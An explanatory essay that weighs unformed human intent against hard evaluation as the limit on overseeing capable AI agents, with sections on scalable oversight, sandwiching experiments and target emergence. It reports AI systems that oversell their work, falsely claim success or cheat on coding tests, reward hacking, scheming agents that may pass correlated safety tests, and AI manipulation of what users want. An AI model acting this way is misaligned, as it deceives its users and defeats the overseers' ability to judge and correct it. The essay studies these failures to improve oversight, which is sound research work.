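# Whether Unformed Human Intent or Difficult Evaluation Will Limit Oversight of Capable AI

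## What a person needs in order to oversee an AI system

Overseeing an AI system means watching and judging what it does, and correcting or stopping it when it goes wrong. To oversee a particular piece of work, a person needs a standard for the work and a way to tell whether the work meets it. AI agents, language models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, now take on jobs so large that people can struggle both to set the standard and to check the work against it. Researchers disagree about which difficulty will limit oversight more.

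Suppose the secretary of a recipe-sharing club asks an agent to build a website. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) give a similar request, "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", as something a person without software training might plausibly type. The request leaves nearly everything open, including whether strangers may read the recipes, who may correct a recipe that someone else posted, and what happens to a member's recipes when she leaves the club. The secretary may not have decided these things, and if the agent decides for her, the site will reflect choices that nobody in the club made. Zhou and colleagues call this the specification gap, and they attribute it to people lacking the knowledge to name their constraints or the time to list them all.

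Now suppose she does know what she wants and has written it down, and two hours later the agent reports that the site is finished. The pages open, the photographs load and she can log in, but she cannot tell whether the site stores passwords safely or whether the backup would restore anything. Zhou and colleagues use the term "verification gap" for cases like this, where the output is too complex for the user to check efficiently. The agent's report may not help her much. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes systems that oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on large tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check.

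The secretary's *intent* is what she wants the site to achieve, so it is also the standard by which she would judge it. *Evaluation* is judging whether a result meets a given standard. Oversight in an organisation takes more than intent and evaluation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a seminar on human oversight, adds well-designed tools and processes and a clear allocation of tasks. Even with excellent procedures, a club would still need both intent and evaluation.

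### Scalable oversight

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes scalable oversight as the problem of training a system when careful evaluation takes too long to do often. In its example, the designers of an office-cleaning robot would like it to maximise how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours. That is too long to spend on every training example, so the designers rely on quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on first seeing the office or whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained to reduce visible dirt can score well by hiding the mess under the rug. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the designers intended. Amodei and colleagues explored a remedy in which the robot sees its true reward, based on the detailed inspection, on only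 a small fraction of its attempts, and learns which quick signals predict that reward and when they stop doing so.

By 2022 the concern had shifted from the cost of supervision to the supervisor's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. More time does little to help a supervisor who cannot follow the work. The term *scalable oversight* now usually means methods for supervising AI systems on tasks where they may outperform the people or systems supervising them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes research into how less capable AI systems could oversee more capable ones.

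Even where careful human oversight works, it will remain too expensive to apply to every action of a very powerful model, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Developers therefore hand much of it to cheaper but less accurate AI judges, which are typically weaker than the systems they judge. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent can also act faster than a person can review its actions.

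The best-known proposals are designed to make judging easier. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. In recursive reward modelling, people supervise a model with help from an AI assistant, and supervise the assistant in the same way. These remain research methods, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such protocols in production.

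The office robot's true objective is the user's reaction after a few hours of looking at the result. This wording leaves open whether the user already had a standard or formed it by looking. The difference hardly matters for a clean office, but it might matter a good deal for a club that has never had a website.

### The sandwiching experiment

A method for supervising systems more able than their supervisors is awkward to test, because nobody is in a position to mark the result. Ajeya Cotra, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), proposed a way round this: pick a task at which a model beats some people and loses to others, then look for ways to help the less capable people reproduce the judgements of the more capable ones. The model sits between the two groups, hence *sandwiching*. Bowman and colleagues set out three roles:

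- The **non-experts** understand the task and act in good faith, but lack some skill or knowledge it requires. They try to get reliable work out of the model, with no help from the experts.
- The **model** has most or all of the skill, but nobody can count on it to apply that skill as people want.
- The **experts** stay out until the end, when they grade how well the non-experts did.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or opening a textbook. Clinicians then check whether they succeeded. The non-experts are in the position everyone may one day be in with respect to AI, except that here someone can catch their mistakes.

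Bowman and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind, in simplified form. Ten hired participants had five minutes to answer each multiple-choice question. Five answered exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, and five answered questions about short stories of about 5,000 words. They could chat with a language model that often made mistakes. The researchers dropped one participant from each group for doing too well unaided, since someone who beats the model doesn't count as a non-expert. On the exam questions, the others averaged 57% unaided and 75% with the model, while the model alone reached 66% at best. On the stories, the corresponding figures were 49%, 77% and 67%. Both groups scored below the published estimates for experts, which were 90% on the exam questions and 93.5% on the stories. They were also overconfident, as they were right 81% of the time on exam questions where their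 pooled confidence reached its ceiling of 99%.

The researchers graded these answers with answer keys, not human experts, and they list their reliance on "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" among the study's limitations. The standard for a correct answer therefore existed before anyone started answering. A human expert would have needed a standard just as much. A web developer who grades the recipe site can tell whether it stores passwords safely, but can't tell whether it is the site the secretary wanted without knowing what she wanted.

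A commenter on Cotra's post made a similar comparison with contracts. A business owner knows roughly what she wants and a lawyer knows the law, so the expert's counterpart is a business owner who also knows the law. Another commenter observed that people mostly agree on the standards for judging medical advice, which may be why it is a convenient example.

Researchers who study less tidy tasks have to supply the standard themselves. Zhou and colleagues wrote requirements documents based on real websites, treated each as the user's true intent, and gave it to a *simulated user*, a language model that plays a person with a given goal so that researchers can test an assistant at scale. The simulated user's instructions contain its intent from the start, while the secretary may not have formed one yet.

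### Stated, unstated and unformed intent

Suppose the agent has to decide how members will find recipes on the site. If the secretary wrote "search by ingredient" in her request, her intent is *stated*. But she may want the site to follow the club's old card index, by course and then by season, and not have said so because it seemed too obvious. That is *unstated intent*, which a person has but has not expressed or cannot easily express. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of 198 interactive AI systems, gives the example of a parent who wants an alert when a toddler is "getting into mischief". The parent knows exactly what counts as mischief but could not write down the criteria. A good question can draw out unstated intent, and when the person cannot put it into words, an example or a choice among options may reveal it.

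The secretary may also never have thought about how people find recipes. Her intent on this point is then *unformed*, and no question could draw it out because she has no answer to report. She is not indifferent, though. If the agent showed her three layouts, she would reject two and work out her reasons while doing so. Ram and colleagues call this kind of gap "indeterminate" and call a gap "underexpressed" when the person has an intent but has not stated it. They distinguish both from indifference, where any reasonable choice will do. For example, the agent can pick the grey of the page footer without asking anyone.

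When the agent proposes layouts and the secretary chooses one, changes it and asks for another round, the two are *co-constructing intent*, which means that both help settle what is wanted through their exchanges. As Ram and colleagues remark of systems that offer options, a different set of options would have led to a different intent.

Unstated and unformed intent are different in principle, but they are hard to tell apart in a person's behaviour. In either case, a person can hesitate when the agent asks what they want, then look at the drafts and point to one. *DuetUI* (2025), a study of people who build interfaces together with an agent, found that all 12 participants in its preliminary round began with a "basic motivation" and worked out the rest after a first result. *DuetUI* concludes that intent emerges through interaction. But someone who had a standard all along, and found it easier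 to recognise than to describe, could have behaved in much the same way.

Judging results can also change a standard that a person has already written down. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues watched nine software practitioners grade a language model's outputs in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept refining those criteria as they graded, and went back to change earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues named this *criteria drift*. It links intent to evaluation, because checking work can change what the checker is looking for.

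### Fuzzy tasks and hard-to-supervise tasks

Tasks also differ in two ways that people often confuse. A *fuzzy task* has no clear criteria of success, so competent judges may disagree about the result. The opposite is a *crisp task*. In a *hard-to-supervise task*, human judgement of the result is systematically wrong. Asking more judges helps if their errors are random, but if they all err in the same direction, it makes everyone more confident without correcting the error.

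The distinction comes from *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute. Its example of a fuzzy task that is easy to judge is recognising a bus in a picture. Hardly anyone could write down rules that separate buses from everything else, but people can tell whether a picture shows a bus without such rules.

| | People judge the result well | Human judgement is systematically wrong |
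|---|---|---|
| **Crisp** | Converting a recipe from grams to ounces | Storing passwords safely, when the judge goes by whether the login page works |
| **Fuzzy** | Recognising a bus in a picture | Deciding what a body of experiments implies about an AI system's safety |

Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium for light waves that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted without supporting evidence. But people can also misjudge work that has a crisp criterion if they cannot apply it. Bowkis and colleagues mention AI-written mathematical proofs that are compelling but false, even though the criterion for a valid proof is about as crisp as any. Much depends on who is judging. A security engineer would have little trouble with the password question, whereas bringing more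 experts to a fuzzy question may only add opinions.

Other writers use "fuzzy" differently. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies it to any task that is hard to evaluate, whether because the goal is unclear or success is hard to check. Cotra uses it for tasks with no adequate automatic training signal, which includes medical advice even where doctors agree. So a claim that fuzzy tasks will limit oversight can mean different things depending on the definition.

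A task can be fuzzy even when the person's intent is fully formed. Someone who asks for pictures of buses knows what they want but has no explicit criteria for it. Conversely, the secretary could have an agent test every feature of her site against a precise specification and still not know which features the club should have.

### What counts as the bottleneck

Both difficulties can be real at once, so it is useful to compare how much the secretary would gain from removing each. A *bottleneck* is the constraint whose removal would improve oversight most, with everything else unchanged. Suppose she could hire either a perfect interviewer, who would leave her with a settled intent, or a perfect inspector, who would tell her without error whether the site met her intent.

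Let s be the chance that she has a settled intent when she judges the site, and e the chance that she judges correctly once she has one. Oversight succeeds with probability s × e. Suppose, for illustration, that s is 0.5 and e is 0.8, which makes the probability of success 0.4. The interviewer raises s to 1 and the probability of success to 0.8, provided that the newly settled cases are no harder to judge than the others. The inspector raises e to 1 and the probability of success to only 0.5. Intent is the bottleneck in this example, but evaluation would be if the values of s and e were swapped.

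Whether unformed intent or difficult evaluation limits oversight more can differ by task. A club that wants an exact copy of its old site on a new server has little need for an interviewer to help it work out what it wants. The answer can also change over time, because once the interviewer has clarified the intent, the largest remaining gain comes from an inspector who checks the work. A more capable agent could reduce the need for the interviewer by asking better questions, or increase the need for the inspector by producing work that is harder to check. Criteria drift complicates the comparison because careful inspection may change what the person wants.

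On one view, the bottleneck in ambitious, open-ended tasks is that people have not yet formed a clear idea of what they want, so oversight becomes a joint effort by people and AI systems to work that out. This view draws on what Fourati, Schütze and colleagues (2026) call target emergence in *The Boundaries of Automation*. On the other view, which draws on the argument of Bowkis and colleagues about hard-to-supervise tasks, people usually know well enough what they want, and the bottleneck is evaluating work that exceeds their ability to check it.

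## The case that unformed intent is the limit

The case for unformed intent rests on a short argument:

1. On some tasks, people have not settled what would count as success before they see results.
2. Overseeing work means comparing results with a standard.
3. So whoever oversees such a task must also help to form the standard.
4. A more capable AI system cannot look up a standard that does not exist.
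5. So progress in AI will not by itself remove this part of oversight.

Fourati and colleagues supply most of these steps, although they mainly want to explain why people would keep taking part in work that AI can do well. Other researchers take the opening premise almost for granted. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for designing AI agents, describes human intentions as rarely complete or stable in advance. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical discovery with the AI system AlphaEvolve, argues that users typically do not fully know how to describe their objective when they start. But someone whose intent is merely unstated could also have trouble describing it.

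### Planners and designers before AI

The idea is older than AI agents. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called the problems of social policy "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as those in chess, where the rules determine whether a move gives mate. Nobody can give a definitive description of a wicked problem, and they held that policies meant to solve one cannot be meaningfully correct or false. Fourati and colleagues add that such problems change as people try to solve them.

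Rittel and Webber reasoned partly that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good. This problem differs from one person not knowing what she wants. If half the recipe club wants a site that anyone can read and the other half wants one for members only, the club may have no formed intent even though every member does. Fourati and colleagues extend their theory to groups like this, but a vote could settle the matter without changing what any member wants.

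Donald Schön, who studied how architects, psychiatrists and jazz musicians work, described the same difficulty in a single person. In *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983), he argued that professionals set problems as well as solve them, and often do both at once. In *Reflective Conversation with Materials* (Schön and Bennett, 1996), he said that a designer's moves always have consequences she did not intend, and he called these surprises *backtalk*. For example, an architect who sketches a building on a slope may find that its form does not suit the contours, and rethink both the building and what she is trying to do with the site.

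Two of his industrial examples show how easily people can confuse unstated with unformed intent. In the 1950s, developers at Gillette honed razor blades twice to make them sharper, but found that the new blades corroded more easily. The developers had surely never wanted blades that rust, and would have said so if asked. 3M sold Scotch Tape for mending books, then found that customers were using it to hang posters and set their hair. It later made a hair-setting tape, a medical tape for splints and a reflective tape for roads. 3M probably had no wish for a reflective road tape when it first sold Scotch Tape.

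In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) watched people define a problem while solving it. They gave nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, two and a half hours to design a litter disposal system for a new Dutch train, and asked them to think aloud. All nine interpreted the brief differently. One of them, 26 minutes in, thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He then asked about the train's toilets, was horrified to learn that they were just such a hole, and decided to change them too. He began designing a container that would suck in all the litter and compress it. Five design teachers later gave his concept the highest mark for creativity and the second-highest overall. Another designer expanded the task from a bin to a whole system, then cut it back when time ran short. Dorst and Cross concluded that creative designers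 develop the problem and the solution together, a process known as *co-evolution*.

This supports the opening premise only indirectly. When the secretary asks an agent for a website, she is the client and the agent does the designer's job. Dorst and Cross studied designers, and the client appeared only on information sheets that the researchers had prepared, so nobody could observe whether the client's standard changed. The designer with the hole in the floor asked to confer with the railway about his reading of the brief, presumably because the railway would have the last word. The five teachers marked the designs separately and agreed reasonably well on overall quality, with a reliability coefficient of 0.71. They could have drawn their standard from the brief or from the designs, since they looked at all nine before marking any.

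Later research gives the idea some support but also complicates it. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports regular episodes of co-evolution in design teams, often started by the team leader. *The Evolution of "Co-evolution" (Part I)*, a literature review, found that researchers had used the term for several distinct concepts.

### Target emergence

Fourati and colleagues consider why a person might keep taking part in work alongside AI. People may have abilities that AI lacks, but AI may acquire them or find another way to do as well. People may also value taking part, because they are accountable for the result or want to learn, but this depends on what they value. Fourati and colleagues add a third reason, which they expect to persist in any case. On some tasks, a person has no complete standard until she has worked with results, so even a perfect AI could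 not meet her standard from the start. They call this *target emergence*. A *target* is whatever at least partly determines what counts as success or failure at a given moment, so it is much the same as intent.

Their main example is a user who asks an image generator for a modern coffee shop. She might ask for a brighter picture with less background blur, which changes the picture. She might ask for rough versions from several camera angles so that the system can refine the best one, which changes how the system works. Or she might look at the pictures and say she wants a warm, quiet neighbourhood café, which changes the standard, so that even an excellent picture of a modern coffee shop now fails. She can change the standard in a single message or send many messages without changing it.

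In ordinary optimisation the target G₀ stays fixed while the system improves its drafts. Fourati and colleagues let the target change as well:

Gₜ₊₁ = Φ(Hₜ)

Here Gₜ is the target at round t, and Hₜ is the history of the interaction up to that round. The history includes earlier drafts and targets, what the person and the AI did, how the person judged the results, and influences that nobody observes, such as lapses of attention. Φ is the partly random process that turns this history into the next target. Two users who both ask for a modern coffee shop may therefore end up with different targets if the system shows them different pictures, or the same pictures in a different order.

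The equation describes this possibility but is not evidence for it, because Fourati and colleagues put no restrictions on Φ. A process that always returned the original target would also satisfy the equation. They acknowledge that the formulation only shows how one could represent target emergence. Their substantive claim is that the target does change on some tasks, at some rounds.

They distinguish three forms of change:

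- A **revealed** target already existed, but the person could not communicate it. A researcher may know what her paper contributes and find the words for it only after several drafts.
- A **refined** target starts as a broad aim and becomes more specific without changing direction. The researcher wants the paper to be persuasive, and decides along the way that this means clear, rigorous and accessible.
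- A **constituted** target is a standard that the interaction has formed, transformed or replaced. A designer sets out to make something minimalist, looks at some alternatives, and decides that accessibility matters more.

The club's card index would be a revealed target if the agent's first draft reminded the secretary to mention it. If she wanted a "friendly" site and realized that this meant large type and no login for readers, she would have refined her target. If she asked for a public site, saw a draft, and decided that the club needed a private archive instead, the archive would be a constituted target.

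Only refined and constituted targets involve unformed intent. Revealed targets are unstated intent, but Fourati and colleagues still describe them as emerging because their definition of emergence includes a target becoming *jointly operative*, which means that the person and the AI share it in enough detail to work from it. Gₜ can therefore change because the AI has learned something, while the person's standard stays the same. So target emergence does not necessarily mean that the person had no standard beforehand. Even the example of the café is ambiguous, because the user says she "realized" that she wanted it, and people use that word both for noticing an old preference and for acquiring a new one.

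An overseer also needs to know when a target is ready to use as a standard. Fourati and colleagues suggest checking how far the target moves from one round to the next. Small movements over many rounds suggest that it has settled, but a person can settle on a target she does not like. They therefore speak of convergence only when she also endorses the target and is satisfied with both the result and how the system is pursuing it. These judgements can differ. The coffee-shop user may love a picture but no longer want one of that kind, so the AI cannot tell from her approval of a draft which standard she is using.

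### Whether the preference was there all along

A sceptic could say that the user always preferred quiet cafés and needed the pictures only to notice it. Fourati and colleagues accept that this may explain revealed targets. They reply that it is less plausible for refined targets, which began as only a broad orientation, and for constituted targets, where the standard itself changed. But these descriptions are their definitions of the two kinds of target, and the sceptic doubts that any real case fits them. Calling the café a constituted target therefore assumes what Fourati and colleagues need to show.

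Another of their examples even favours the sceptic. A person at first regards quality and cost as equally important, then puts more emphasis on quality after seeing that the options all cost about the same. Someone whose standard never changed would do the same, because cost would no longer help her choose.

A better reply is to ask what it would mean for the preference to have existed already. The secretary has never considered whether members may correct each other's recipes, but she would react in some way if the agent raised the question. If a tendency to react counts as an intent, nobody has an unformed intent about anything. Such tendencies also don't always amount to a single standard. She might favour open editing if the agent first showed her a recipe full of mistakes, and oppose it if the agent first showed her a quarrel between two cooks. In that case there is no fact about which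 policy she preferred beforehand. The sceptic has a stronger case if she would reach the same decision whatever the agent showed her first.

This reply succeeds only if the order of examples affects what people come to want, which has to be tested by experiment. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on many earlier experiments to argue that even asking people about their preferences can change those preferences. Fourati and colleagues propose looking for similar effects when people work with AI, but they warn that it could look much the same if people had described what they wanted incompletely or had just changed their minds.

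The sceptic could also argue that the secretary's standard existed all along in her deeper values, and she only had to apply it. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants and practical goals to commitments that form part of a person's identity and abstract values such as security. The secretary may have believed in sharing recipes freely long before she had any opinion about editing. Many refined targets fit this description. But Kanwal and Tran note that values shape choices without determining them uniquely. A belief in sharing recipes does not determine who may edit them, so an inspector who knew only the secretary's values would have trouble marking the site.

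### Whether better inference would be enough

Capable AI may become better at working out what people want. Fourati and colleagues concede that when a person has a stable target but communicates it badly, better inference can reduce the need to ask her about it. The same should hold when a human colleague would understand a request from shared background and an AI would not, which they also class as a revealed target. An agent that had read ten years of the club's newsletters might never have to ask about the card index. So revealed targets give no lasting reason for people to take part.

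With refined and constituted targets, the AI has no finished target to infer. Ram and colleagues likewise point out that systems that try to recognise what a user wants often have no complete intent to recognise. This reply is sound if some targets really are unformed, and it casts doubt on an assumption behind much current research. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) observe in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that machine-learning researchers tend to treat intent as "latent but stable", which means good questions can recover it. Researchers in human-computer interaction tend to think that people construct their intent through reflection and comparison.

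Jo and colleagues take their title from the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water, falls asleep, and wakes to a flooded room. An AI assistant makes a comparable mistake, which they call *premature execution*, when it treats a vague request as a complete specification and makes decisions the user has not yet made. To measure this, they propose multiplying three quantities at each turn: how firmly the system commits to a particular result, how unclear the user's intent still is, and how much revision follows. They then add up the products across turns.

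Jo and colleagues also tried two existing methods for training assistants to handle vague requests. CollabLLM often produced polished work before the user had engaged with the main decisions, and STaR-GATE tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. These were qualitative trials on a few scenarios, so they do not show how common either failure is. Jo and colleagues would instead have the assistant estimate how far the user's thinking has progressed, and leave more decisions to the user while that thinking is still abstract. But they also blame these failures partly on tacit intent, which the user has formed but not stated, and which better inference might well recover.

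### Predicting where a person would end up

Prediction poses a harder problem. An AI might predict what the user would want after a week of looking at pictures and deliver it on the first day. The AI still could not look up a standard that did not exist, but this would hardly matter if it could predict the standard she was going to form.

Fourati and colleagues reply that such predictions would be extremely difficult, because small errors build up over a long interaction. An appendix illustrates this with a simple model. The target is either 0 or 1, which could stand for the modern coffee shop and the neighbourhood café. In each round it switches with probability ε, which is less than one half, and otherwise stays the same. The switches are independent of each other. The AI knows the starting target and the value of ε, but has no advance information about when a switch will happen. Its prediction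 for any one round is therefore right with probability at most 1 − ε, and its prediction of all T rounds is right with probability at most

(1 − ε)ᵀ

If ε is 0.05 and T is 100, this is about 0.6%.

The calculation is correct, but it concerns the whole path, and the objection depends only on the endpoint. An AI can give the user the café she will eventually want without knowing in which round she will change her mind. In this model the endpoint is unpredictable too. The chance that the target after T rounds is the same as at the start is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)ᵀ, which is barely above one half for the same numbers. But this is because the user in the model never settles and is as likely to change her mind in round 100 as in round 1, whereas the objection concerns a user who does reach a stable target.

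Suppose the user still has a 5% chance per round of moving from the coffee shop to the café, but can never move back. The AI's best guess at her whole path is then right only 5% of the time, while its prediction that she will want the café after 100 rounds is right 99.4% of the time.

The Dutch train study offers a real example of a predictable destination. The information sheets mentioned newspapers in several places and gave their share of the bins' contents as 40%. All nine designers thought of collecting newspapers separately, which also changed how they saw the problem, and all nine believed the idea was original. So did the 21 students who had worked on the same brief in earlier studies. Anyone who had watched a few of these sessions could have predicted that the next designer would have the same idea. The finished designs would have been harder to predict, because some designers just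 attached a newspaper rack to the bin while others worked on the scale of a carriage or a whole train.

Fourati and colleagues also point out that some people keep exploring and never reach an endpoint. This does little to help an overseer, who would still have no final standard to judge by.

A better reply, and a good one, is that a correct prediction is not enough by itself. If the AI correctly predicts that the user would come to want a neighbourhood café, and skips the exploration to show her a picture of one at once, she may reject it because she has not made the comparisons that would have led her to prefer it. She can only judge the picture by a standard she actually holds, and what she wants now is different from what she would come to want.

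But she may also take one look and say the café is perfect. Pictures changed her mind in the original story, and the AI has just shown her another picture. Fourati and colleagues give no evidence about how often people need the longer route. Their reply establishes that the user has to do something before the predicted target becomes her own, but she might have to do very little.

If targets do depend on history, the predictor faces a further difficulty. The AI's own behaviour is part of that history, so where the user would end up depends on how the AI behaves. The AI then has to choose which target to bring about, and prediction does not tell it how to choose. That power creates a danger of manipulation. *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* (Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework in which people and AI systems construct objectives together,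 and identifies manipulation as a considerable risk of that framework.

### Persuading the person

The AI could also predict the café, draw it, and give the user such good reasons for preferring it that she agrees on the spot. Fourati and colleagues answer that the explanation would have helped form her target by raising new considerations or changing her priorities. In their view, this would still be co-construction, compressed into a single persuasive exchange.

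This defends the theory by defining co-construction too broadly. If anything that leads a person to endorse a target counts as co-construction, then no AI could make it unnecessary, and the theory tells us little about how people will work. Fourati and colleagues set out to explain why *substantive* human participation might persist, but here the user just reads one message and agrees with it. They are right that a standard becomes hers only if something changes in her mind, but that is a much weaker claim.

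The secretary example is also too weak to show that unformed intent is the bottleneck in oversight. If an AI could settle what she wants with one good message, a perfect interviewer would add very little. She would still have to judge whether the AI's reasons were good, and that evaluation could be hard if the AI knows far more about websites than she does.

### From a necessary step to a bottleneck

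Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that people must form a standard on some tasks. Fourati and colleagues acknowledge that other tasks don't require this, such as formatting references, transcribing speech and converting units. Dutta and colleagues add chess and Go, where the full objective is easy to specify. A single project can involve both kinds of work, as when a designer explores alternatives until her priorities are stable and then automates the routine implementation.

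People can also oversee much of the work when they have formed only part of a standard. Whatever the secretary decides about editing, she will want the site to store passwords safely and keep members' addresses private, and someone can check both before she has chosen a layout. An agent that lies about having tested the backup fails by any standard she is likely to form. She can object to how the agent behaved even though her unformed intent makes it hard to say whether this is the right site for the club.

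For unformed intent to be the bottleneck, people would also have to lack a settled intent on many of the tasks that matter most, and be fairly good at judging results once they had one. Fourati and colleagues argue that s, the chance that a person has a settled intent, is below 1 on some tasks, and that more capable AI will not simply remove the problem. They do not estimate s, and their argument has no bearing on e, the chance that a person judges correctly once their intent is settled.

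The café example makes the difficulty of evaluation easy to overlook, because anyone can see whether a picture shows a quiet café. The paper also describes a scientist who uses AI to investigate an unfamiliar biological mechanism. As the AI proposes hypotheses and points out anomalies, she may find that the interesting question is about a different mechanism. Once she has settled on that question, she still has to find out whether the AI's answer is true.

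## The case that evaluation is the limit

Many important goals can be stated in a sentence. A bank wants login code that attackers can't bypass. A company about to release an AI agent wants to know how likely the agent is to secretly work against it. Neither would gain much from an interview to work out what it wants. The hard part is deciding whether to rely on the code or the estimate once it has been delivered.

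The argument that evaluation is the bottleneck generalises from such cases:

1. On many of the tasks that matter most, people can say briefly and in advance what they want.
2. On some of these tasks, human judgement of the results is systematically wrong.
3. Training an AI system on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.
4. Where a single failure is very costly, people cannot use trial and error to expose the errors that remain.
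5. So oversight can fail on these tasks even though people know what they want.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that premises 2 to 4 hold for *alignment research*, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. They do not discuss whether people know what they want, so premise 1 is an addition to their argument. An opponent is most likely to attack that premise.

The bank and the AI company differ on premise 4. If someone breaks into the bank's system, engineers can find the flaw and fix it, and much software gets safer this way. The AI company may not get the chance to do this if its agent can do irreversible harm.

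### When AI agents assess their successors

Several researchers have proposed handing alignment research over to AI agents step by step. Each generation of agents would work with people to study the next generation and estimate the probability that the next agent is not *scheming*, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues call this estimate an *overall safety assessment*. If the probability is high enough, the company would deploy the new agent, which would then help to assess its own successor. The estimate also has to be calibrated, meaning that about one in a hundred of the agents given a 1% chance of scheming should be schemers.

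Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with a programme in which no agent sabotages anything and the assessment is still badly wrong. They set aside the possibilities that the plan fails because the agents sabotage the research or because nobody finds a way to make the next agent safe.

Much depends on a task called "measuring what you care about". A company cannot test an agent by letting it do serious harm, so researchers rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave, and probes that read a model's internal activity. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a substitute implies about the agent's behavior in the world.

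The evidence that people make such judgements badly comes mostly from the history of science, including physicists' belief in the luminiferous aether. Physics recovered from its mistakes because later experiments exposed them. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Charlie Griffin, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), explains that it may work even worse in alignment, because feedback that is safe to get is often indirect. A new drug can be tested safely in a petri dish, but the results may mislead, and giving it to patients to find out whether it works may kill them. Someone training an AI to make money can move from a virtual trading account to a real one and then to a whole company, learning something at each stage. Alignment research may have no such path, because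 the direct test is to deploy a misaligned *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than people.

The aether example supports premise 4 better than premise 2. It shows that a whole field can be wrong for decades, but not how often today's researchers misread a safety experiment.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

A research programme can go wrong in a single result, or in how people combine the results. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors may be harder to spot in AI research than in human research. Optimisation pressure, mistakes unlike those humans make, and arguments humans can't understand affect single results. The large volume of research and the correlation between results mainly affect how people combine them.

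Optimisation pressure is the mechanism behind premise 3. Suppose an agent's drafts contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones. After review, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain, so the share of subtle errors has risen from 20% to 69%. Training on the reviewers' verdicts strengthens this effect, because it teaches the model to avoid whatever they penalise and rewards the mistakes they miss. Human researchers also write for reviewers, but training changes the model directly in response to each verdict.

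Still, 26 errors are better than 100, so concentrating errors where reviewers miss them does not by itself make AI research worse than human research. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research could contain more errors.

Alien mistakes are ones that a person would be unlikely to make. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. Models can also sometimes tell who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model might recognize a test from details that no reviewer would think to check. But unfamiliar mistakes can still be easy to spot. The file name is obvious once someone looks at it, and reviewers who work with agents every day will probably learn to check file names.

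Arguments beyond human understanding might use new concepts, or rules of thumb that an agent has extracted from more data than anyone could read. No amount of practice would help reviewers evaluate such arguments.

Some models already produce work that looks better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both models date from April 2026. The testers could catch these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't measure how much misleading work goes unnoticed elsewhere.

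### Ten papers that share an assumption

People can also combine correct results into a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave and that theory is wrong, the evidence in all of them fails.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of scheming before anyone tests it. Ten teams then test it by the same method, which has a 90% chance of being valid for agents of this kind. If the method is valid, each test has an independent 50% chance of catching a schemer. If it is not, no test ever catches one. An agent that is not scheming always passes. A single test therefore misses a schemer with probability

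0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

and every paper reports this figure correctly.

All ten tests come back clean. An assessor who treats them as independent calculates that a schemer would pass all ten with probability 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agent is scheming then falls from 20% to about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,600. But an invalid method fails ten times out of ten, so the correct probability that a schemer passes every test is

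0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.101

which leaves a 2.5% chance of scheming, or about 1 in 40. The assessor's figure is some forty times too low, and none of the papers contains an error.

More tests of the same kind would hardly lower the 2.5% chance of scheming. Even a thousand clean results would leave it at 2.4%, whereas one clean test by a different method, with the same miss rate but an unrelated assumption, would bring it down to 1.4%.

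Trusting every AI-written paper less by the same amount is no substitute for knowing what the papers have in common. If the assessor assumed that each test misses a schemer 80% of the time, ten clean results would leave her with a 2.6% chance of scheming, which is almost exactly right. But a hundred clean results would leave her with a chance of about 1 in 20 billion, when the right answer is still 2.4%.

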